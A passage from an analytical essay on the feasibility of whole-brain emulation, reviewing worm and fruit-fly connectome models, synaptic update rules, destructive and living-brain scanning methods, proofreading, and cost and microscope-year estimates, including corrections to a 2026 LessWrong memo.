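The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the obvious animal for testing whether a wiring map is enough to emulate a nervous system. It is about a millimetre long and has some 300 neurons. In 1986, after about 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system that included roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and 2,000 connections to muscles. No one has yet produced a faithful emulation of the worm, a point critics of emulation often raise.

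The 1986 map was less complete than its reputation suggests. White's team combined images from several worms, including a larva and a male. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* noted in 2011 that the map also had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, although largely the same neurons touch each other.

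A complete map would still lack the numbers needed to run a model. It wouldn't directly show how strong a connection is or how quickly it acts, and it wouldn't always show whether the connection excites or inhibits. Researchers can measure some of these values with an electrode, but they have to cut the worm open and can measure only one or a few cells at a time. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has had to borrow values for many ion channels from other species. Its virtual worm can crawl, but it doesn't yet learn or find food by smell.

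BAAIWorm, a model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, does better. It simulates 136 neurons in fine detail and places them in a virtual body, which zigzags towards food as a real worm does. The team checked individual model neurons against electrical recordings of five representative cells, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model's activity is therefore only partly a prediction from the worm's wiring. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a more recent model, which concentrates on the neurons that help control movement.

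Fitting a model of the whole worm would require good recordings of the whole worm, which don't exist. Schons explains that a crawling worm's head, which is 50 micrometres wide, swings nearly twice its width every second, while the body bends into loops that tracking software can't follow. He says the best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that moves. Zanichelli and colleagues give a higher figure for moving worms, citing recordings of about 150 neurons in the head. Those recordings lasted 16 minutes per worm, at fewer than two images a second.

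More data would improve predictions, but perhaps slowly. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from the trend that predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested the wiring map more directly. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to purple light and glow when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched how the others responded. In 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity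 of the other, directly or through neurons in between.

The team then simulated the same experiment with a model based on the connectome. Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other, and stronger predicted responses tended to go with stronger real ones, so the wiring did contain useful information. But on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored below 0, which is worse than predicting the average response for every pair. Adjusting the strength and sign of each connection to fit the measurements helped, but agreement remained poor, so wrong estimates of synapse strength could not explain all of the error.

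Some of the missing communication bypasses the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift to other cells and bind to receptors there. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. In normal worms, stimulating a neuron called RID affected several cells it isn't directly connected to, and these responses shrank or vanished in the mutants. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, some of them in less than a second. That is a small fraction of the 1,310 connected pairs, but the researchers regard 53 as a lower bound.

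The mismatch may also have had other causes. The wiring data came from different worms than the recordings, and the engineered worms crawled at less than a fifth of the normal speed when free to move. The model's assumptions about timing may also be wrong. Human brains may rely less on drifting neuropeptides for fast signals, because the molecules would have to travel much further.

Despite these results, a dead worm could still contain the necessary information. The cells that responded to RID have receptors for the neuropeptides it produces, and a scan that labelled the right molecules could detect both. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* describes a draft map of this "wireless" network, based on anatomy, gene activity and laboratory tests of which molecules bind to which receptors. The worm results are strong evidence that recording only the wiring is not enough, but much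 weaker evidence against davidad's proposal to measure the proteins as well.

### What wiring predicts in the fly

Models based on wiring have worked better in the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with a single adjustable number that agreed with 91 percent of 164 experimental results. Besides the wiring, the model used a prediction of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases to decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

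The most convincing check was to shuffle the strengths of the connections at random. With the real connectome, stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons always activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. After shuffling, this happened in only one simulation out of 100, so the model's success depends on the details of the map.

The model also made unexpected predictions. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracts flies to slightly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though too weakly to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Both predictions held when the team activated the neurons with light in living flies. In the grooming circuit, two groups of sensory neurons connect to the same cell with similar numbers of synapses, 103 and 78. The model predicted that only the first group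 would activate the cell strongly, and recordings confirmed this.

The headline figure of 91 percent makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is. It includes 106 cell types that the team activated one at a time to see whether the fly would extend its proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, but only 14 had any effect, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92. The model found ten of the 14, with one false alarm, which is far better than chance. Without this experiment, Shiu and colleagues put the accuracy at 84 percent.

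The model missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by inhibiting an inhibitor, because inhibiting a neuron in the model has no effect unless something else is stimulating it. It also missed the role of a type called Usnea. Disabling a gene that these cells need to make neuropeptides impaired feeding, as silencing the cells had, which suggests that Usnea communicates through neuropeptides. The model also leaves out gap junctions, the shapes of neurons and internal states such as hunger. Shiu and colleagues expect it to perform poorly wherever neuromodulation or signalling outside synapses is important, and cite the worm atlas as evidence.

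Training can supply some of the missing numbers instead. Researchers give an artificial neural network the fly's wiring, train it on a task that the real circuit performs and then compare its neurons with real ones. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for motion detection in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Shiu and colleagues point out that such models need a clearly defined task and have many more adjustable numbers, 734 in one example. Even 734 is tiny compared with the number of synapses in the fly's brain, so most of the model still comes from the wiring. But the task is extra information that doesn't come from the scan. Researchers know what a motion-detecting circuit is for, but nobody could specify the task performed by the part of a brain that holds someone's memories of school.

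The fly and worm results conflict less than they seem to. Shiu's team mostly tested whether a strong signal would get through well-studied pathways, while Randi's team compared the size of the response in every pair of neurons they could measure. The worm also depends unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses, and many of its neurons don't fire spikes. A human brain might resemble the fly's in some circuits and the worm's in others. Eon Systems, which Shiu has since joined, built the virtual fly by connecting a brain model to a body, but this doesn't add the chemistry that the model lacks.

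### The rules by which a brain changes

All these tests cover seconds or minutes. Over longer periods the brain itself changes, and an emulation needs update rules, the rules by which its neurons and synapses change with experience. It helps to divide the brain's state into a fast part v, mainly the voltages of its neurons, and a slow part w, which includes the strengths of its synapses:

v(t+1) = F(v(t), w(t), I(t))

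w(t+1) = w(t) + G(v(t), w(t), m(t))

Here I is sensory input, m stands for neuromodulators, F describes fast signalling, and G contains the rules for how w changes. A scan of a preserved brain estimates w at one moment. It can't measure G directly because it doesn't record any changes in w.

One common type of learning rule depends on timing. If a neuron fires just before the neuron it connects to, the synapse between them becomes stronger, and if it fires just after, the synapse becomes weaker. The size of the change and how close together the spikes must be can vary between kinds of synapse. Suppose two synapses both have a strength of 10 when a brain is scanned. One gains 1 unit each time its neurons fire in the right order, and the other gains 0.1. After 100 repetitions, their strengths are 110 and 20. Real synapses have limits on their growth, but a scan that recorded only their strengths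 would still miss this difference.

A static brain scan could show the state of each synapse without showing the rules by which it changes, just as a photograph of a chessboard shows where the pieces are but not how they move. Someone who had watched other games could still play on from the photograph, because the rules are the same in every game. The rules for synapses may be similar enough between people for the same approach to work. The molecules that carry out these rules are present in the synapse, so a scan could identify the kind of synapse and researchers could look up how that kind behaves. If the rules also depend on a synapse's own history, the scan would have to record whatever molecular trace that history left.

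No reference yet exists for predicting how a synapse will change from its visible features. To create one, researchers would have to watch synapses change in living animals, then preserve the same tissue and find out which features predicted the changes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that data on structure and function from the same individual are exceptionally rare, and that recordings in every species they studied cover at most a hundredth of a lifespan. Their scale for plasticity runs from synapses that never change to a brain that grows and prunes connections, and their scale for learning runs from seconds to years. The worm would be a good place to start, since it can learn to associate a smell with food. A convincing emulation of a trained worm would keep the preference it had learned and acquire new ones at a realistic rate.

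Without update rules, developers could still run a frozen emulation, which has the brain's fast signalling but can't learn. If the scan captured its synapses accurately, it might recognise friends, speak its native language and answer questions about its past. It could follow a conversation only as long as ongoing neural activity retained what had been said, and perhaps not even that long, since short-term changes in synapses may help people hold things in mind. It would be worse off than H.M., who could at least learn new physical skills. Developers might guess the missing rules, but wrong guesses could gradually damage the memories and character that the scan had preserved.

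## Destructive scanning: mapping a preserved brain synapse by synapse

Every complete wiring map so far comes from dead tissue. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres, so researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. Zanichelli and colleagues compare mapping the brain to mapping the Earth. At 20 nanometres, a human brain contains 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels, a little under a third of the pixels in a map of the whole planet at one pixel per square millimetre.

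### Preserving the brain

Brain tissue starts to deteriorate within minutes of losing oxygen, so preservation has to begin at death or very soon afterwards. In animal experiments, technicians anaesthetise the animal, then kill it by pumping a fixative through its blood vessels. The usual fixatives are aldehydes such as formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde, which bind neighbouring proteins together and hold them in place. The process is irreversible, because the bonds that keep a synapse in shape also stop its proteins from working.

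A human scan might start years after the donor's death, and fixed tissue slowly degrades. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation is meant to prevent that decay until the scan. Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described the method in 2015, after trying it on rabbit and pig brains. They fixed each brain with glutaraldehyde, then spent several hours replacing much of its water with ethylene glycol, a common antifreeze. When they cooled the brain to −135°C, it became a glassy solid without forming ice crystals, which would have torn its membranes. Electron microscope images taken after rewarming showed intact synapses and traceable fibres in many regions.

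This is good evidence that the wiring can survive long storage, but weaker evidence about the chemistry. Glutaraldehyde can alter proteins so much that antibodies no longer bind to them, and antibodies are the main tool for finding out which receptors a synapse contains. The best method for preserving the shape of a synapse may therefore make its molecules harder to identify. Human donors would also be harder to preserve than healthy laboratory animals, because clots or swelling in a dying person's brain can block the vessels and keep the fixative from reaching some regions.

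### Cutting the brain for electron microscopes

Electron microscopy has produced nearly all the large connectomes. Technicians first stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes stand out. Electrons don't penetrate far into tissue, so the brain has to be imaged in extremely thin layers.

*From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to image brain tissue layer by layer. In one, a machine cuts the tissue into sections and collects them on tape, and a microscope photographs them in order. In the other, a microscope photographs the top of a solid block, a blade or beam removes that surface, and the microscope photographs the layer underneath. Sections on tape are usually 30 to 100 nanometres thick. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which gives better detail in depth but takes much longer.

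The fastest machines split their electron beam into 91 smaller beams that scan neighbouring spots at once. They can record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect an average of only 100 to 200 million a second over months of operation, including time for repairs and sample changes. An advanced microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again.

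The resulting greyscale images show the outline of a synapse and often the packets of neurotransmitter inside it, but not which receptors are on the receiving neuron. Jain and Lichtman note that AI models can infer some types of cell and molecular features from subtle textures in the images. These predictions help identify a neuron's type, but they are less useful if two synapses of the same kind differ in ways the images don't show.

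### Swelling the tissue instead

A light microscope can't separate objects closer together than about 250 nanometres, or 550 nanometres in depth. Expansion microscopy gets round this limit by enlarging the tissue. Balwit describes the process in *Barcoding Brains*. Technicians soak a slice of brain in the ingredients of a gel much like the absorbent material in nappies. The gel forms throughout the tissue and attaches to its proteins. Rinsing removes salts and fatty molecules, leaving negative charges along the gel that repel each other, and the slice swells while roughly keeping its shape. The technicians can then embed it in a second gel and swell it again.

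In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues reported a version called LICONN in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*. They took a piece of mouse cortex measuring 396 by 109 by 22 micrometres and expanded it to about 16 times its original size in each direction. A standard light microscope could then resolve details of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 nanometres in depth. Imaging took 6.5 hours. The team traced the cells with software developed for electron microscopy and corrected the results by hand, achieving accuracy comparable to that of electron microscopy.

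LICONN's main advantage is that it can show molecules and wiring in the same piece of tissue. The team used fluorescent antibodies to mark proteins on both sides of the synapses, which let them distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. They also labelled a gap junction protein, but it belongs to astrocytes, a kind of glial cell, so mapping electrical links between neurons would need a different label.

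Another method has imaged more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain by staining it repeatedly. That approaches the dozens davidad expects an emulation to need, but a scan would also have to reliably estimate the number of receptors from the brightness of each label. The LICONN team trained software to predict the positions of some synaptic proteins from structural images alone, which might reduce the number of staining rounds.

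Expansion can distort the tissue if the gel swells unevenly. Most protocols work on slices only 50 to 70 micrometres thick, which software then has to fit back together. Rinsing out the fats also removes much of the membrane, although researchers have developed protocols that label membranes as well.

### Barcoding neurons

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation in California, combines expansion microscopy with a different way of tracing neurons. Its researchers inject harmless viruses carrying genes for 18 marker proteins. Each infected neuron produces a random subset of these proteins, which acts as a barcode. Once the brain is fixed and expanded, antibodies make the markers glow, so software can match two pieces of the same neuron even if it can't follow the fibre between them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than it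 was with single-colour labelling, and could bridge gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

Eighteen markers, each either present or absent, give 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible barcodes. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so more than 300,000 of them would share each barcode on average. This is manageable as long as those neurons are far apart, but a neuron that connects to 5,000 others would have about a 2 percent chance of sharing its barcode with at least one of them. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 markers, about 10 million neurons in a human brain would still share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, though their positions would often distinguish them.

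A bigger problem is getting the barcodes into the cells. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* describes a demonstration that reconstructed a "sparse set of neurons" in a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus.

Barcoding would also require a human donor to agree to gene therapy throughout the brain some time before death, because neurons can only make the marker proteins while they are alive. Barcodes could not help map a brain that was preserved without this treatment.

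### Imaging with X-rays

X-rays penetrate tissue much further than electrons, so a scan would need far fewer cuts. Researchers get a bright enough beam from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator. In 2020 Kuan and colleagues imaged pieces of tissue up to a millimetre long at a resolution finer than 100 nanometres, which is enough for many neurons but not for every axon. In 2023 Bosch and colleagues resolved individual synapses at better than 40 nanometres by cooling the tissue and embedding it in a resin that withstands radiation.

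Radiation damage to the tissue is the main limit on X-ray imaging, because smaller details require a higher dose. Synchrotrons also have long queues of users. One consortium intends to image an entire human brain with X-rays, but at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is far too coarse to trace its wiring. X-ray imaging is attractive for emulation because the sample can survive the scan, so researchers could still put it under an electron microscope afterwards.

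| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | Synchrotron X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A few nanometres in each image; section thickness limits depth | About 20 nanometres sideways, 50 in depth | Better than 40 nanometres in small samples |
| Voxels per second, per instrument | 100–200 million | 17 million | No established rate for large volumes at synaptic resolution |
| Molecular information | Little, mostly inferred from shape and texture | Many proteins, with repeated staining | Little so far |
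| Main failure | Lost or damaged sections break the trace | Uneven swelling distorts the trace | Radiation damages the sample |

On present evidence, expansion microscopy suits emulation best because it can record the proteins that a wiring diagram omits. However, electron microscopy has been used on large volumes for much longer, and nobody has yet shown that the expansion method LICONN works reliably on even a cubic millimetre.

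### Tracing and proofreading

The software that traces cells through the images can mistakenly split one neuron into pieces or merge two neurons into one. A merge can be especially damaging because it may give a neuron thousands of connections that belong to another cell.

Even rare tracing mistakes add up over the length of an axon. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If the software makes an independent mistake once in every 10,000 steps, the chance of following the whole axon correctly is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. With one mistake in every million steps, the chance rises to 95 percent. At that rate the software would still make about five mistakes on a 10-centimetre axon, and human brains have many long axons.

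People find and correct these mistakes by proofreading. According to Schons, proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a large mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At $10 an hour, 40 hours costs $400, and that may cover only the part of the axon near the cell body.

The most promising improvement is PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025. It proposes several ways of joining the fragments of a neuron, then uses a model trained on thousands of checked neurons to identify which result looks biologically plausible. Its developers report an 84-fold increase in proofreading throughput, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, on high-quality electron microscope images. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that other researchers still need to test it on different kinds of data.

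Correcting a trace by plausibility makes sense for a reference map of a species. It is slightly riskier for copying a person, because the software may replace a real oddity with something more typical. Human cortex contains unusual structures such as knotted axons, so a proofreading system for emulation would need to be tested on unusual neurons as well as score well on average.

### What researchers have mapped

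The FlyWire project published a complete map of an adult female fruit fly's brain in 2024. The brain has about 140,000 neurons in less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre. Balwit puts the map's cost at over $40 million, or nearly $300 per neuron, with about 95 percent of it spent on proofreading.

In September 2026, Janelia Research Campus, a laboratory near Washington, and Google Research released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the map took ten years and contains more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synaptic connections. International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports over 300 million connections. The articles may be counting different things, since a single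 release site on one neuron can face several other neurons, but neither explains the difference.

The male map also shows that a brain's wiring holds information that a list of its cell types would leave out. Most types of neuron are the same in both sexes, but some of these shared types connect to different neurons in males and females.

Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammalian brains. The MICrONS consortium published a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in 2025, containing an estimated 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* gives 200,000 neurons, a figure that probably includes other types of cell. The consortium cut the sample into about 25,000 layers, and the data fill 1.6 petabytes. Before preserving the brain, the researchers recorded activity in about 75,000 of the neurons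 while the mouse watched videos. These recordings make the dataset unusually valuable for learning how structure predicts activity, but proofreaders had cleaned up only about 1,700 axons by January 2025.

In 2024, Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of a similar volume of human cortex, using tissue removed during epilepsy surgery. It contains about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, but only around 100 of the neurons have been fully proofread. Jain and Lichtman point out that such a sample is one-millionth of a human brain, so even a perfect map of it would contain very little of what makes one person different from another.

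Larger maps are in progress. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google has imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish after recording 70,000 of its neurons, and Schons expected the finished map in 2026. NINDS, the US government institute for neurological disorders, announced 11 grants under the BRAIN CONNECTS programme, projected to total $150 million over five years. Two of the projects each aim to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. One of them, led by Harvard, seems to have lost government support in 2025, though its technical work continues.

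### The price of a whole mouse brain

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in roughly 500 cubic millimetres. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map one with electron microscopes. E11 Bio (2024) breaks the estimate down as follows:

- imaging would cost $300 million over five years;
- aligning the images and tracing the cells would cost $400 million a year for two years;
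- proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion over 7 to 15 years.

This comes to between $8.1 billion and $22.1 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues give a much lower figure for proofreading, more than $1 billion, which suggests that these projections are very uncertain.

The newer estimate is $100 million in five years. Schons attributes the change to expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. Balwit says E11 Bio expects the same price and timetable, but that nobody yet knows how much labour barcodes will save. But later in his essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse map would cost in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, and later ones tens of millions.

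A rough calculation suggests that these advances would not be enough on their own. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by 84 gives $83 million to $250 million. Alternatively, checking 500 cubic millimetres at PATHFINDER's rate would take about 7.4 million hours, or $74 million at $10 an hour. Proofreading would therefore use most of a total budget of $100 million or exceed it, so the plan needs barcodes to reduce the cost further.

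Imaging looks more affordable. LICONN covers about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year on one microscope, so 74 microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years. If each cost around $300,000, all 74 would cost about $22 million, compared with Wellcome's figure of $300 million for electron microscopy. Staff, chemicals and extra rounds of staining would add to this.

The $800 million for aligning and tracing is harder to dismiss because none of the three advances was designed mainly to reduce it, although cheaper computing and more efficient software might. Adding together the savings from these methods is also risky because nobody has yet combined them at scale. PATHFINDER's results come from electron microscope images, while the $100 million plan relies on light microscopes, and E11 Bio has barcoded only a small fraction of the neurons in a small sample.

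The evidence supports a cost far below Wellcome's estimate, but $100 million is still a target for a new process. Schons's more cautious figure of a few hundred million dollars seems a better guide for the first mouse. The 10-cubic-millimetre projects should help to settle this by testing whether the savings hold for larger samples.

### How many microscopes a human brain would need

A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. The number of microscope-years it would take, meaning years of continuous work by one microscope, is

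N = V / (v × r × T),

where V is the volume of the brain, v the volume of a voxel, r the number of voxels imaged per second and T the number of seconds in a year, about 31.6 million.

Divided into voxels 10 nanometres on each side, the brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. An electron microscope imaging 200 million of them a second would need about 190,000 years. The LICONN demonstration imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. Running continuously at that rate, one microscope would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year and need roughly 900,000 years to cover the brain's 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

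LICONN used an ordinary microscope, so scanning could be much faster. A microscope called ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times LICONN's rate. At that speed, the same scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years.

| Imaging method | Mouse brain, microscope-years | Human brain, microscope-years |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 200 million voxels per second | 79 | 190,000 |
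| Electron microscopy, 100 million voxels per second | 158 | 380,000 |
| LICONN as demonstrated | 370 | 900,000 |
| LICONN's voxels at ExA-SPIM's speed (hypothetical) | 7 | 16,000 |

Nobody has built the instrument in the last row. With fourfold expansion, ExA-SPIM has a resolution of 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth, equivalent to about 1 and 3 micrometres in the expanded tissue. With LICONN's 16-fold expansion, the same optics would resolve roughly 60 and 190 nanometres in the original brain, still too coarse for the thinnest axons. Expanding the tissue 50-fold would improve this to 20 and 60 nanometres, but it would also turn a human brain into 150 cubic metres of gel, and Zanichelli and colleagues list controlling distortion at 40- to 50-fold expansion as an unsolved problem. New lenses may be a more practical way to reach the required resolution.

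The figure of 16,000 also assumes that the microscope never stops. Electron microscopes average less than a tenth of their burst speed over long periods, and if a fast light microscope slowed as much, the total would rise to 160,000 or more. Each additional round of staining would add another full scan if it had to cover the whole brain at full resolution. If an emulation needed data on dozens of proteins, these extra scans could cancel much of the gain from faster optics.

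### Checking the 2026 memo

The LessWrong memo that priced an emulation at $40,000 an hour gives similar totals, but it mistakenly says that 20 electron microscopes scanned a whole mouse brain in about four years. No one has done this. The figure is Zanichelli and colleagues' calculation of how long the scan would take at 200 million voxels per second per microscope. The arithmetic is right, so the memo's total of 190,000 microscope-years for a human brain is still a reasonable projection.

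Actual projects may be slower than the instruments' theoretical pace. The Allen Institute plans to use two 91-beam microscopes for five years to image up to 10 cubic millimetres. At that rate, a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would take 500 microscope-years, more than six times the calculated figure. Part of the five years will go into developing the method, so later scans should be faster.

The memo also estimates that a human brain would make 30 to 40 million sections, each 30 nanometres thick. A machine that could slice the whole brain from front to back, about 180 millimetres, would produce 6 million. In practice, technicians would first divide the brain into smaller pieces. Cutting 1.2 million one-millimetre cubes into 33,000 sections each would produce 40 billion, a thousand times the memo's upper estimate. The memo may have counted 1,200 cubes, one for each cubic centimetre of brain,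 instead of 1.2 million.

The memo's appendix has two more mistakes of this kind. It gives the size of a one-millimetre cube after 16-fold expansion as 16 centimetres on each side, but the correct figure is 1.6 centimetres, so the laboratory would need far less space than the memo allows. It also gives 6.5 hours as the time to image each cube with LICONN, but that was the time for a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. A full cube would take 6,500 hours, or about 117 at ExA-SPIM's speed. Neither mistake affects the memo's headline figure of 16,000 microscope-years.

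### What a human scan would cost

The memo puts electron microscopy of a human brain at around $100 billion, which looks low. Schons reports Wellcome's estimate for imaging a mouse brain as $200 million to $300 million, and scaling this up 2,400 times for a human brain gives $480 billion to $720 billion. In the optimistic scenario, expansion microscopy would be much cheaper. It could finish in a year with 16,000 fast microscopes, which would cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, or $2.8 billion to $4 billion in total. Using 1,600 microscopes would cut the hardware cost to a tenth but extend the scan to ten years, if the machines lasted that long.

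Proofreading could easily cost more than the microscopes. Even at PATHFINDER's rate, proofreading a human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 9 million people. At $10 an hour, this comes to about $180 billion. Human emulation therefore requires almost entirely automatic proofreading, while a large but imperfect improvement might be enough for a mouse.

Schons assumes that this will happen, and estimates about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each one after that. He reaches this estimate by multiplying the cost of mapping a mouse brain by 1,000. Imaging costs depend on volume, though, so 2,400 would be a better multiplier for them. At $200 million for a mouse, that gives $480 billion for a human. Mass-produced microscopes would bring this down, but Schons's estimate could still be several times too low even if the mouse figure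 is right.

Storing the data is less of an obstacle. With voxels 10 nanometres wide and two bytes per voxel, a human brain would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, roughly 15 percent of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. One compression method shrinks electron microscope data by a factor of up to 128 while still allowing software to trace the neurons. At that maximum, the scan would take up about 19 exabytes, which the largest computing companies could store. Imaging the brain in a year would generate about 600 trillion bits a second before compression. The detectors at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, already produce raw data faster than that.

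However, compression would mean deciding in advance which details are unimportant, so Zanichelli and colleagues recommend keeping enough of the raw data to see structures inside cells.

### One scan per brain

Destructive scanning kills the donor and uses up the brain, so the same person can't be scanned again with a better method. For the best preservation, technicians would have to start pumping in fixative while the donor's heart was still beating or immediately after it stopped. Doing this to a healthy volunteer would kill them, and most legal systems would treat it as homicide. People close to death are more plausible donors, but illness may have damaged their brains.

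Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation could preserve the brain of someone who died before scanning technology was ready. The brain could be stored until researchers had improved the technology and tested it on many animals. However, better scanning wouldn't recover anything that the fixative had destroyed or washed away.

The most serious risk is failing to measure something that turns out to matter. Suppose researchers scan a brain with labels for 20 proteins, then discover from work on mice that a 21st determines how quickly synapses change. Whether they could still measure it would depend on the scanning method. An ion beam vaporises the tissue, and some knife-based microscopes discard each slice. Sections collected on tape or a silicon wafer can sometimes be stained and imaged again, as can expanded gels, and X-rays leave much of the sample intact. For a human brain, it might be worth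 scanning considerably more slowly to keep the tissue for later measurements. Even then, the tissue would survive only a limited number of rounds, and no one could go back to record how the neurons behaved when the donor was alive.

Routine accidents would also matter more than in ordinary research. If technicians divided a brain into 1.2 million cubes and processed 99.9 percent of them, they would lose 1,200 cubes. At the density of Shapson-Coe's sample of cortex, the lost cubes would contain about 19 million neurons, as well as sections of axons that connect cells elsewhere. People often recover from losing more tissue than this, so scattered losses might do little harm. Losing the same amount from the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, could be far worse.

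Researchers who ruin a mouse sample can start again with another mouse, but they can't replace a human donor. Before attempting the process with a person, they would want to complete all of it in animals, from preservation to a working emulation, and to record the donor's memories and habits in enough detail to check the result. If the emulation then did something unexpected, they could consult that record but could not question the donor.

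## Scanning a living brain from outside or with implants

If a scan left the donor alive, researchers could repeat it with better equipment and ask the donor about anything odd in the emulation. "Scanning a living brain" can mean reading its fine structure, including which neurons connect and which proteins each synapse contains. It can also mean recording the brain's activity, meaning which neurons fire and when.

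An emulation needs a map of the brain's structure to capture the donor's memories, and recordings of activity to fill in what the map leaves uncertain and to check the finished model. Recordings can't replace the map, because they capture only the memories in use at the time, and an hour in a scanner won't activate everything someone knows. They are also a poor guide to wiring. If neuron A usually fires just before neuron B, A may excite B, or a third neuron may excite both. Researchers can find out by stimulating A and watching B, as Randi's team did in worms. But the available ways of stimulating a living human brain affect large groups of neurons at once, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

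### Physical limits on recording

The standard analysis of what physics allows is about activity. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, estimated what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain. Their co-authors included davidad. They assumed that a recording method must:

- sample each neuron 1,000 times a second, often enough to catch spikes lasting about 2 milliseconds;
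- add no more than about 40 milliwatts of heat, which would warm a half-gram mouse brain by 2°C;
- displace no more than 1 percent of the brain's volume.

For each method, they then calculated how quickly its signal fades in brain tissue and how many sensors or how much energy it would need. They call the results first approximations. The heat limit is probably too strict, and the 1 percent limit is a guess, since the animal experiments they cite displaced less than a tenth as much tissue. Recording technology has improved greatly since 2013, but the physical properties of light, sound and water that the calculations rely on have not changed.

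### Magnetic resonance imaging

MRI picks up radio signals from hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water. A strong magnet makes slightly more of the nuclei point one way than the other, and only this excess produces a signal. At a field strength of 1 tesla, the excess is about one nucleus in 100,000. That gives plenty of signal in a voxel one millimetre wide. A voxel 20 nanometres wide, small enough to trace axons, would contain about half a million hydrogen nuclei, and only about five of them would contribute to the signal.

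Repeating the measurement improves the signal-to-noise ratio only in proportion to the square root of the number of repeats. Making a voxel ten times narrower in each dimension cuts its signal by a factor of 1,000, so making up the loss takes a million repeats.

The water also moves during the measurement. In a time t, a water molecule typically drifts a distance

d = √(6Dt),

where D is about 2,300 square micrometres per second. In 100 milliseconds it drifts 37 micrometres, which is wider than most cell bodies. To keep the drift down to 20 nanometres, the measurement would have to finish in about 30 billionths of a second. Marblestone and colleagues conclude that MRI based on water can't do much better than 40 micrometres at ten images a second.

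Functional MRI, the version that tracks brain activity, is much coarser because it measures changes in blood oxygen. Blood flow takes a second or two to respond to activity, and the response spreads over about a millimetre. The best scans of a whole human brain have voxels one millimetre wide, each averaging over tens of thousands of neurons.

Electrodes on the scalp are much faster, taking 250 to over 1,000 readings a second, but the skull blurs their signals over a centimetre or more. Magnetic sensors outside the head have a similar problem. *On the Technology Prospects and Investment Opportunities for Scalable Neuroscience* estimates that about 50,000 neurons must be active together before such sensors can detect them.

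### Light microscopes

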